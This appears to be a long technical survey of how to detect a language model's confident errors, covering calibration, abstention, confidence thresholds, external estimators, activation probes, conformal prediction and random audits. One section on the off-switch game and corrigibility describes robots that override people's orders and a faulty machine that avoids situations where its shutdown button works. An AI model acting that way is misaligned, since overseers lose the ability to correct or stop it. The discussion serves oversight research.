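A model can therefore make the same error consistently and still show some doubt about it. This is probably because the answers to trivia questions appear in many texts, so a model that names the wrong boxer on every attempt may still have learned enough about the right one to lower its confidence.

The AUROC is fragile because there were few errors. One more error, made with more confidence than every right answer, would have cut DeepSeek's AUROC from .956 to about .86. The result also depends on checking the answer key carefully. The automatic scoring had wrongly marked four of DeepSeek's answers and three of Claude's as errors, and such answers look exactly like confident mistakes.

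In a second test, DeepSeek wrote 100 statements about people's lives and gave its confidence in each. Its confidence averaged 92% for the 83 statements that Wikipedia supported and 83% for the five that Wikipedia contradicted. It gave one of those five a confidence of at least 90%.

### Abstention in current models

Developers rarely publish calibration figures for their newest models, so most of the evidence on these models comes from abstention. A model that declines to answer when unsure is in effect reporting low confidence.

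AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the company Artificial Analysis, gives separate figures for accuracy and for what it calls hallucination. The hallucination rate covers only questions that a model fails to answer correctly, and it is the share of these on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's model had the lowest rate among those that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. It can have failed on at most 55% of the questions, so it gave wrong answers to no more than

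.55 × .042 = .023,

or 2.3% of them. That is a strong result for self-report. When this model lacked an answer, it nearly always declined to give one.

Knowing more does not make a model better at declining to answer when it doesn't know. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience but ranked 15th for avoiding hallucination. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* ranked Fable 5's successor, Claude Fable 5.2, first for accuracy and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

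Developers can also change how often a model abstains without making it better at recognising its errors. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, when answering factual questions without access to sources, declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower.

A low hallucination rate limits how many confident errors a model can make on the test questions. However, the remaining wrong answers are those for which the model reported no doubt, and they would include any misprint it learned. Like calibration, the rate applies only to the mix of questions tested.

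### Which trained errors self-report has caught

Self-report has worked best where training left the model with some evidence against its error. Low confidence and abstention have revealed many gaps in knowledge, and even some trivia mistakes that a model repeats every time. Confessions have revealed cases where the model broke an instruction and could recognise that it had. Models have also reported strong tendencies, such as writing insecure code, that conflict with what they learned elsewhere in training.

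Self-reported confidence has failed to reveal most of the plausible false facts that Slocum and colleagues planted, most of the misjudged stereotypes, and many faulty programs that looked reasonable. A reviewer told to look for bugs can find some of the faults in a program, and a probe can find traces of many planted facts that direct questions miss. Neither the model's answers nor the probes revealed the error when nothing in the earlier training contradicted a false event.

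## Oversight that waits for the model to express doubt

An overseer can set a threshold for self-reported confidence, so that the system acts on every answer that reaches it and passes the rest to a person. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) recounts that statisticians have studied such rules at least since Chow's 1970 work on a "reject option". The system's coverage is the share of questions it answers itself, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

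### Which errors pass the threshold

Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 answers. Misprints in the training texts cause 100 of them, each stated with 97% confidence. The other 900 come from slips and gaps in knowledge, with confidence spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

| Threshold | Other errors accepted | Misprints accepted | Misprints as a share of accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10% |
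| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 80% | 180 | 100 | 36% |
| 95% | 45 | 100 | 69% |

The threshold multiplies the ratio of systematic to other errors by

(share of systematic errors accepted) / (share of other errors accepted).

At 95%, the ratio rises from 1/9 to 1/9 × 1/.05 = 2.2.

The rule is still useful, since it cuts accepted errors from 1,000 to 145. But it gives reviewers a misleading picture of the model. At a threshold of 95%, they find 855 errors, none of them misprints. If developers retrain the model on the reviewers' corrections, the misprints remain.

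In *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (Huang, Pei and Wang, 2026), two language models matched 2,000 garbled payment records to lists of merchants, and the system accepted a label only if both models agreed. Raising the confidence required for a match from 70% to 86% cut the number of wrong matches from about 12 to 5. In another 46 cases, both models wrongly reported that no merchant on the list matched. These errors remained at both thresholds, and even with no threshold, so raising the threshold increased their share of the accepted errors from 79% to 90%. None was among the 367 records set aside for review. The study did not trace the 46 errors to the models' training, so they show how the filter works rather than how common trained errors are.

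### Thresholds on stated confidence

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves that recalibration doesn't change the available combinations of coverage and risk if it keeps scores in the same order without creating ties. If g is the recalibration and τ is the threshold, the answers with score c ≥ τ are exactly those with g(c) ≥ g(τ). Such recalibration only makes the threshold easier to interpret.

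Shen also gives a way to certify a threshold with labelled answers. For each possible threshold, one counts the errors among the accepted answers and calculates the highest true error rate that is reasonably compatible with that count. If n accepted answers contain no errors, the 95% upper limit for a threshold fixed in advance is

1 − .05^(1/n).

It takes 29 answers without an error to certify an error rate below 10%, and 299 to certify one below 1%. Trying several thresholds requires a stricter limit.

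Shen applied this to the verbalized confidence of eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 200 labelled questions from each of two sets. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set received a certificate when the permitted error rate was 20%, and none did when it was 10%.

| Certified combination | Error rate without deferral | Coverage | Error rate among accepted answers |
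|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

On ARC-Challenge, the models were accurate enough without deferral. Deferral brought the error rate below the limit only on TruthfulQA, where the model had to hand over more than half of the questions. The models were small, so stronger ones may do better.

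The certificate relies on an answer key, so it counts systematic errors along with other errors. It no longer holds if the questions change. When Shen applied thresholds from ARC-Challenge to TruthfulQA, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

An overseer could instead tell the model the penalty for an error and let it decide when to abstain. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that they would gain one point for a right answer, lose λ points for a wrong one, and get nothing for abstaining. By the rule given earlier, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 99% for a penalty of 100. The models almost never abstained, even at that penalty.

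Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence from outside the models. On HLE, a set of very hard exam questions, this improved every model's average score for penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-nano's score, scaled by the size of the penalty, rose from −.688 to −.004, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −.517 to −.169. But all ten scores stayed below zero, the score for declining every question. The threshold at these penalties is at least 10/11, so all the remaining losses came from errors made with a stated confidence of about 91% or more.

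Models can also abstain often without applying the threshold they were given. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), twelve versions of small open models received a rule that made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. Larger models may respond better. Moon notes that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had always abstained.

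A model's stated confidence may also track its willingness to commit to an answer more closely than the answer's correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and state their confidence, then decide in a later step whether to give the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". In four models that did not reason at length, confidence stated on a labelled scale predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by .05 to .26 in AUROC. Calibrated token confidence mostly showed no such gap, and it separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. The result for stated confidence also held in four reasoning models.

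This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding, because a model can abstain on the answers it is least confident in and still not abstain more often when the penalty rises. But if stated confidence mainly reflects which answers a model will stand by, a confidence threshold does little to catch the wrong answers it stands by.

An AI's reported confidence can be least useful when a person most needs it, such as when the two disagree. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and Hou, 2026) studied 24 quiz matches in which 23 expert players worked with AI agents. When a player and an agent disagreed, the agent's reported confidence was about as good a guide as chance.

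### Abstention and differences between groups

A confidence threshold can raise average accuracy while making the system worse for some people. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five image and text datasets in which an irrelevant feature often goes with the right answer. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not yet have had treatment.

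Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the model abstained more, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained less or lost accuracy. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how one sentence relates to another, abstaining on half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more, because its more confident predictions for that group were more likely to be wrong.

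Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which equals the confidence score if an answer is right and minus that score if it is wrong. Their score is 0 at 50% confidence and 1 at about 88%. With a threshold τ, the model abstains on margins between −τ and τ, so its accuracy on the rest is

P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)].

Suppose the margins in two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for the majority and on −0.5 for a minority. Without a threshold, accuracy is 84% for the majority and 31% for the minority. With a threshold of 1, accuracy is 96% for the majority and 18% for the minority. Abstention removes the doubtful cases in both groups, and most of the minority's remaining cases are confident errors. For symmetric distributions with a suitable shape, including bell curves, Jones and colleagues prove that raising the threshold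 increases accuracy if accuracy without a threshold is at least 50%, and decreases it otherwise.

The hospital's misprinted drugs are such a group, since the model is right about only 18% of them. If the margins for these drugs also followed a bell curve, a stricter threshold would make the accepted answers about them less accurate.

To remedy this, Jones and colleagues trained the model to minimise its loss on the worst group instead of its average loss. Accuracy then became more similar across groups, and abstention improved accuracy on the worst group too. The method requires a group label for each training example, and for the misprinted drugs it would also require the correct doses.

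Another option is to set a separate threshold for each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) found that with a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the permitted level in up to 47% of trials when the mix of groups changed. Thresholds for groups defined partly by difficulty removed these failures for two of three models on ARC-Challenge, but lowered coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder test, one of the two models abstained on every question.

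Choosing a different confidence score helps in some settings and hurts in others. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) compares two scores for models that classify photographs, the score of the top class and its lead over the runner-up. On birds shown against land or water, using the lead left the least-covered group further behind, with a gap 2.5 to 5.5 times as large as with the top score. On a broader set of photographs, using the top score alone raised the error rate in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 percentage points.

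Abstention can also bias conclusions drawn from the accepted answers. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) compared tools that infer demographic groups from people's names. The tool that was most accurate on the names it classified produced the largest bias in an estimated age gap, because the names it left out were related to the outcome under study.

Forcing a system to answer every question does not necessarily make it fairer. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* cites a 2021 result by Schreuder and Chzhen that a classifier without the option to abstain cannot always satisfy certain fairness criteria.

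### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a decision-theoretic counterpart to the deferral rule. A machine is designed to maximise value to a person but is uncertain of U, the value of a possible action. It can take the action at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person allows the action when U is positive and switches the machine off when U is negative.

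Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)] to the machine. Without asking, the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). The value of deferring is the difference,

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The machine's incentive to let a person switch it off is never negative, because a person who knows U, the value of the machine's action to them, blocks only harmful actions. The incentive is positive whenever the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative. Such a machine has a reason to leave its off switch working without being told to.

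Suppose the machine gives a probability of 99% to a value of +10 and 1% to a value of −5. Then

E[max(U, 0)] = .99 × 10 = 9.90,

E[U] = .99 × 10 − .01 × 5 = 9.85,

so asking is worth .05. If asking costs .1, for instance because it takes up the person's time, the machine acts without asking. If the true value is −5, the person loses 5 that a question costing .1 would have saved.

More generally, if the machine gives probability p to the harmful outcome and would otherwise act, asking is worth 5p. With a cost of .1, it asks only if p is above 2%. This is a deferral rule with a confidence threshold of 98%, and it misses confident errors for the same reason.

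Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave out any penalty for asking, but they consider human error, which has a similar effect. If the person wrongly blocks 1% of good actions, the machine expects to lose .99 × 10 × .01 = .099 by asking, more than the .05 it expects to gain. Their example is a self-driving car that should not give an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of human error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics.

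The person must also know something the machine does not. A nurse who learned the 50 mg dose from the same handbooks as the machine would approve it, so asking that nurse would not catch the error, however uncertain the machine was.

### Machines with a mistaken model of human preferences

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the study of mistaken models to later work. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order from a person at each step and can follow it or do something else. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features. Only the person knows the weights, and the robot estimates them from the orders.

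If the person sometimes gives poor orders and the robot's model is right, the robot can do better than one that always obeys. It learns what the person wants and overrides orders that don't serve that aim, obeying less as its estimates improve.

The same process goes wrong if the model leaves out features that the person cares about. An order that makes sense because of a missing feature looks like a mistake to the robot, which overrides it. In simulations, robots whose models lacked features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the right model, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

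Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether a robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders (ten in their simulation) unconditionally. For each order, it infers preferences from that order alone and checks whether the order is the best choice under those preferences. If the check often fails, the model is probably missing features, and the robot keeps obeying. In the simulation, the test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not worsen the results of the others.

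The test works only if the flaw shows up in the robot's predictions. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot that confuses a better action with a worse one. Because it treats the two as the same action, it predicts every order correctly and passes a test of this kind, but then performs the worse action every time.

Carey's main example is a sign error. A risky plan is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. A safe plan is worth 1. A correct machine learns θ from the person's orders and takes the risky plan only if θ is 0. But in 10% of cases, the programmers have typed a plus instead of the minus. The faulty machine values the risky plan at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that plan whatever the person orders.

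This machine is uncertain about the person's preferences and could learn θ perfectly. But it is not uncertain about the sign, so nothing it learns about θ changes its decision. In 5% of all cases the machine is faulty and θ is 1, and the result is −50. These cases lower the average result by 2.5, while the others raise it by at most .5 × 2 + .45 × 1 = 1.45, so the person would do better not to use the machine.

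A shutdown button does not help if the machine decides whether to obey it, because the faulty machine also expects to gain by continuing. If the programmers hard-code the machine to stop when told to, the person can order the safe plan and shut down any machine that starts the risky one, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But if the machine can avoid situations where the button works, the faulty machine will, and the benefit disappears.

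Carey also considers changing the machine's rewards. With a large reward for shutting down, even a correct machine shuts down and accomplishes nothing. Compensating the machine for whatever it loses by shutting down works if avoiding the button leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the button brings even a tiny gain, such as a spare part taken from the button.

### Possible remedies and their costs

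One remedy is to give the machine a wider range of hypotheses about what people want and how its own information could be wrong. Milli and colleagues' results support this, since extra features made the robot more obedient and did not stop it from eventually learning the right preferences. A wider range can help even if it doesn't reveal the truth. The earlier reasoner that allowed for copied texts never determined whether 50 mg was right, but it still assigned a 10% chance to the dose being wrong. With the payoffs above, a 10% chance of harm makes asking worth .5, well above the .1 penalty for asking.

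However, such a machine would ask about every dose for which it had the same kind of evidence. Its hypotheses also cannot cover every possibility. Carey points out that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so programmers must use approximations, which can contain errors.

Designers can also make the machine less certain than its evidence warrants. If it gives harm a 3% probability instead of 1%, asking is worth .15 and the machine asks. Over 1,000 such actions, asking reduces value by 100 but prevents losses of only 50 if 1% of the actions are harmful. If 5% are harmful, it prevents losses of 250. To decide how much uncertainty to add, designers therefore need to know the real rate of harm, which the machine's own confidence doesn't reveal. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence.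 Keeping a given incentive to defer reduced value more when the machine had more actions to choose from.

The remaining option is for the system to defer to people however confident it is. Carey recommends a small, verified module that can shut the system down even if the rest of the program contains serious errors. The system must also have no incentive to remove or avoid the module. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but does not provide one. The drawback of this kind of deference is that the system also obeys when the person is wrong. Milli and colleagues give the example of a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual control.

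A hospital could apply the same idea by having a pharmacist confirm every dose of certain drugs, whatever the model's confidence. A pharmacist with an independent source would catch the 50 mg dose at 97% confidence as easily as at 60%, but would spend most of the time confirming doses that were already right. Checking a random sample would take less time but miss most individual errors.

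## Separate estimators of a model's reliability

A hospital that distrusts a model's stated confidence can instead use an external estimator, a procedure outside the model that predicts whether the model's answer is right. One example is a second program trained on the model's past successes and failures. An external estimator cannot use information about the model that is available only to the model itself, so its value depends partly on how much of that information there is.

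### Tests of privileged access

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets out a test of whether a language model has privileged access to its own internal state. A person trying to remember a name has this kind of access, since they can often tell whether they know it when an observer can't. A model with privileged access should judge its own state better than a second model that sees the same prompt and text. Accurate self-reports alone don't show such access, because the second model might be just as accurate.

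Tests of this kind have given mixed results. According to *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026), Binder and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on examples of their own behaviour predicted their own hypothetical choices better than other models could, though often only in simple settings. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model, when trained to predict its own behaviour, did no better than the other model trained on the same data.

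An overseer mainly needs to know whether a model can predict its own errors. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer an MMLU question correctly, and trained Qwen2.5-72B to make the same predictions about Llama. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. This near-tie is weak evidence, because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have been right about as often.

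When the predictors could also read the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did. Qwen is also more accurate on MMLU, so knowing the subject apparently mattered more than having written the answer.

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) tested 20 models on six benchmarks, covering general knowledge, academic subjects, law, scientific programming and two sets of mathematics problems. They asked each model whether it could answer a question and separately had it try to answer. Then they compared the models in pairs. If one model said it could answer and the other said it could not, the first should have done better more often than not.

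Differences in confidence barely tracked differences in performance, with an average correlation of .037 for general knowledge and .072 for one set of mathematics problems. Between models of similar overall accuracy, the correlation disappeared everywhere except on that mathematics set, where reasoning models had often solved the problem when asked whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, which they define as judging an ability without using it. An estimate based on a trial run is still useful to an overseer, but it would not reveal a misprinted dose, because the model would answer 50 mg again.

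For each benchmark, Moran and Whiting also asked one or two models the same confidence question 20 times and used the share of "yes" replies to predict success. The average reply of all the models predicted a model's success better than its own repeated replies did in six of seven comparisons and practically tied in the other. On general knowledge, for example, the average had an AUROC of .750 for predicting Claude 3 Haiku's success, compared with .622 for Haiku's own replies. Even a crude classifier that counted features such as "maybe" and "wait" in a model's reasoning about its confidence predicted success better than the model's replies on three benchmarks.

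Ashuach and colleagues provide the best evidence on the other side. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the internal activity of either that model or another model working on the same question. Over all questions, using the model's own activity gave no consistent advantage. But the three main models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, succeeded or failed together on about 75% to 80% of the questions, so one model's activity was a good predictor of another's success.

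Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On these, reading the model itself helped with factual questions but not with mathematics. The advantage was small, between .015 and .034 in AUROC on TriviaQA in a version of the test that included a larger model. The published figures imply that the better probes averaged only about .52 on these questions, where chance is .50. A model may therefore have some private information about whether it will remember a fact, but not enough to decide which answers to check.

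Such information would help little against the misprint, because the model recalls that dose easily. Ashuach and colleagues cite Chi and colleagues (2025), who found that the internal states that produced wrongly recalled facts were indistinguishable from those that produced correct answers.

### Training a predictor of correctness

If models have little privileged access to their own reliability, an external estimator may estimate a model's reliability at least as well as the model can, provided it has a record of the model's past answers.

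1. Collect questions whose correct answers are known, and have the model answer them.
2. Compare each answer with the ground truth and label it right or wrong.
3. Set some questions aside for testing, together with every answer to them.
4. Train a predictor on the remaining questions, answers and labels. It gives each answer a probability e of being right, and its loss is −ln e if the label says "right" and −ln(1 − e) if it says "wrong".
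5. Test the predictor on the questions set aside, and recalibrate it if necessary.

The loss is smallest when e equals the share of "right" labels among answers that the predictor cannot tell apart. If the predictor can recognise the hospital's misprinted drugs, and the labels correctly mark 18% of the answers about them as right, it should learn to give those answers 18%, even though the model that wrote them would still state 90%.

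Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters as a separate estimator. They trained it on 32,419 answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to questions from 20 benchmarks, some with images. The team favoured benchmarks on which strong models are right 20% to 80% of the time, because easier ones contain too few errors to learn from. The estimator reads the question, the answer and the names of the benchmark and the model. Its estimate comes from the probabilities it assigns to two tokens that stand for "correct" and "incorrect".

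The table compares the estimator with the models' own stated confidence on 1,953 answers to new questions.

| Estimate | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | .610 | .299 |
| Stated confidence, recalibrated | .610 | .034 |
| Stated confidence combined with answer length | .649 | .021 |
| Pinocchio | .863 | .107 |

Recalibrated confidence is closer to the true frequencies than Pinocchio's estimates are, but it is much worse at identifying which answers to check.

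Some of Pinocchio's AUROC comes from predicting which questions are hard. As described earlier, an estimator that ignores the answer can reach .83 by doing this. Averaged over the individual benchmarks, Pinocchio's AUROC was .793. Hayes and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, using 397 questions that some models got right and others got wrong. Pinocchio's AUROC was .726 there, so it also distinguishes right answers from wrong ones when the question is the same. Adding or removing phrases such as "I think" hardly changed the results, which suggests that Pinocchio does not just detect hesitant wording.

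On hard text questions, Pinocchio also did better overall than methods that rely on repeated sampling. For Llama-3.1-8B, Pinocchio had an AUROC of .811, while semantic entropy had .476, slightly worse than chance. The advantage nearly disappeared on chemistry questions, where Pinocchio scored .583 and the best sampling method .579, and a sampling method did better on olympiad mathematics.

Pinocchio also made confident errors. It rated 48 wrong answers, about 5% of all the wrong answers in the test, as more than 90% likely to be right. These errors were most common on questions about images, where the answer read well but did not match the picture.

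Xiao and colleagues tested whether an estimator should specialise in one model. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, including Qwen3-8B itself, and another only on Qwen3-8B's own record. The first copy predicted Qwen3-8B's errors better (AUROC .867 versus .835), but it also had about eight times as many training examples.

They then gave the estimator progressively more information, and its accuracy rose with each addition. From the question alone, it can learn which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. With the chosen option, it can also use what it has already learned about the subject to judge the answer, and with the full response, it can use the wording too.

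Other estimators rely less on past answers. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, La and Ong, 2026) measured how well the steps of a model's reasoning fit together and match its images, sound or video. Combining these measurements took as few as 25 labelled examples, but the gains over sample agreement were small and inconsistent. The measurements can also miss errors in the input, because a calculation that starts from a misprinted dose can still be coherent.

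### Probes that read internal activations

As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. In *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, Ha and Vo (2025) trained a probe, a classifier that predicts an answer's label from these activations. They fed each question and the model's answer back into the model, recorded the 4,096 activations that a middle layer produced for the answer's last token, and labelled the answer to provide the training data.

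The classifier can be very simple. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, used one that calculates

u · h + b,

where h is the list of activations, u is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The probe predicts an error if the result is positive. Training it does not change the model, and using it costs almost nothing, but the overseer needs access to the activations, which developers of closed models do not usually give.

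Probes can work on longer tasks too. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) studied agents that carried out tasks by running shell commands, querying databases or writing Python. Across nine combinations of task and model, the best method based on activations reached an AUROC between .70 and .84, while recalibrated token confidence reached .45 to .70. One of their probes averages the activations at each action the agent takes. Another measures how much the internal state changes from step to step.

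All these comparisons used training and test tasks from the same benchmark, so the probes may have learned signs of error specific to one kind of task.

### Results on unfamiliar subjects

Ha and Vo trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others. The table gives the AUROC for two older models on exam questions (MMLU), reading comprehension (RACE) and everyday situations (SWAG).

| Model | Trained on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on RACE | Tested on SWAG |
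|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | MMLU | .718 | .671 | .547 |
| Llama2-7B | RACE | .663 | .746 | .534 |
| Llama2-7B | SWAG | .547 | .520 | .776 |
| Mistral-7B | MMLU | .762 | .731 | .664 |
| Mistral-7B | RACE | .735 | .786 | .649 |
| Mistral-7B | SWAG | .640 | .640 | .835 |

Every probe did worse on datasets other than the one it was trained on, and for Llama2 the probe trained on SWAG was close to chance on the other two. Adding token probabilities to the probes' inputs usually helped.

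Cohen and colleagues found a likely reason when they trained probes on 16 datasets and compared the learned weights u. The weights from different datasets were mostly unrelated, and most probes performed near chance on other datasets. Probes trained on one set of mathematics problems, however, often worked well on others. The models therefore seem to have several separate signals of error instead of a single general one. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) likewise reports near-random performance outside the training data, both for simple probes and for more elaborate detectors.

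Estimators that read text have transferred better. Xiao and colleagues trained one on MMLU and tested it on TriviaQA, where its AUROC of .896 matched that of an estimator trained on TriviaQA. Its calibration error was higher, at .105 compared with .023, but fell to .031 after recalibration on 5% of TriviaQA.

Hayes and colleagues left out five benchmarks at a time and found almost the same AUROC on the excluded benchmarks (.875) as on the included ones (.877). On thirteen models whose answers Pinocchio had not been trained on, the AUROC averaged .814 and was .804 for GPT-6 Astra. For four open models among the thirteen, recalibration on 100 labelled answers reduced the calibration error from .259 to about .06.

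Performance depended heavily on which models' answers were used for training. An estimator trained only on answers from the four most capable models had an average AUROC of .649 on eleven new models. Adding answers from three less capable models raised it to .814.

These tests show that some signs of error are common to many subjects and models, but not that an estimator would detect a misprint in a subject it has no labels for. Nothing in the answer "50 mg" distinguishes it from a correct dose, so the estimator would need information about medicines to detect the error.

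### Wrong labels and shared sources

Wrong labels mislead an estimator just as a mistaken grader misleads a model in training. Suppose the hospital marks the model's answers against a handbook with the same misprints, and 380 of the 400 answers about the misprinted drugs match it. An estimator that recognises these drugs will score best against these labels by giving the answers a 95% chance of being right, though only 18% are. If a better model later answers "5 mg", the estimator will tend to reject that answer.

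An estimator could learn a systematic error from its training labels even if few of them are wrong. Hayes and colleagues audited the 12,972 labels for Pinocchio and found problems in 18. Such errors hardly matter if they are scattered over many subjects, but 18 labels that all approve the same wrong dose could be enough for an estimator to learn that the dose is correct.

The estimator can also inherit the original error when every label is correct. Suppose the hospital has correct labels only for antibiotics. The estimator learns from them that an answer is usually right if it matches the information about medicines from its earlier training. If the estimator started as a language model trained on the misprinted handbooks, it will also rate "50 mg" as correct, because that dose matches the handbooks. A probe has a similar problem. It learns to recognize the model's activity when the model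 recalls a fact, and the model also recalls the misprinted dose.

Correct labels for the misprinted drugs solve both problems because the labels would differ between the two worlds described earlier. The estimator needs labels for only some of the drugs in the family. If it learns that most answers about 40 of the drugs are wrong, it can lower its estimate for the others too.

### Conformal prediction

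Conformal prediction guarantees how often its set of possible answers contains the right one. It does not require the model's confidence to be calibrated.

Suppose the hospital wants sets that contain the right dose 90% of the time. It takes 99 questions with known answers and calculates a score for each:

score = 1 − the model's confidence in the correct answer.

The method sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as q. For a new question, the set contains every dose to which the model gives a confidence of at least 1 − q, which is 5% if q is 0.95.

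In general, with n labelled questions and a permitted failure rate α, q is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The guarantee is then

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α.

The 90% guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the labelled questions and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new question's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores. The set contains the right answer if this rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. Ties between scores can raise this probability but not lower it.

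This probability is an average over both new questions and the possible sets of labelled questions. For a particular set of 99 labelled questions, the true coverage usually lies between about 84% and 96%. For a set of 999, it usually lies between 88% and 92%.

The guarantee can hold even when coverage is low for one group of questions. If the hospital's sets contain the right dose for 93% of questions about ordinary drugs and 18% of questions about the misprinted ones, coverage is 90% overall. The set for a misprinted drug may contain only "50 mg", which looks like certainty.

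Suppose the model gives the true dose a confidence of .1% whenever it repeats a misprint, so each of those questions has a score of .999. Only about 3.3% of the hospital's questions have such scores, so the threshold for a 90% guarantee can be well below .999. A 98% guarantee would have to cover some of those questions, which would raise the threshold to .999. The set for every drug would then contain any dose with a confidence of at least .1%, which would often be too many doses to be useful.

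When the clinic opens and 40% of the questions concern the misprinted drugs, coverage falls to 63%. The guarantee no longer applies because the new questions are not exchangeable with the old ones.

The hospital can calculate a separate threshold for each group. A 90% guarantee then requires at least nine labelled questions per group, because k would otherwise exceed the number of scores. The sets for the misprinted drugs would become large enough to include the true dose for 90% of questions. A pharmacist could not tell from such a set which dose is right, but its large size would be a reason to check.

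As with multicalibration, somebody has to identify the group and provide correct answers for it. Without further assumptions, a procedure that uses a limited sample can guarantee coverage for each individual question only if its sets are often too large to be useful.

### Random audits

In a random audit, a reviewer checks a random sample of answers against an independent source. The sample does not depend on the model's confidence or on an estimator, so every error is equally likely to be included.

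If the true error rate is ε, the probability of finding no errors in n random checks is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this to .05 gives the 95% upper limit used earlier to certify a confidence threshold,

ε = 1 − .05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln .05 is almost exactly 3.

| Checks without an error | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors that 10,000 answers could still contain |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
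| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 3,000 | .1% | 10 |

A clean audit of 100 answers is therefore compatible with hundreds of errors.

Checking 100 random answers from the hospital's original test of 10,000 would find about ten errors. This matches the model's stated confidence of 90%, so an auditor who only counted errors would be satisfied. About four of the 100 answers would be about the misprinted drugs, and about three of those would be wrong. The other 96 would include about seven errors.

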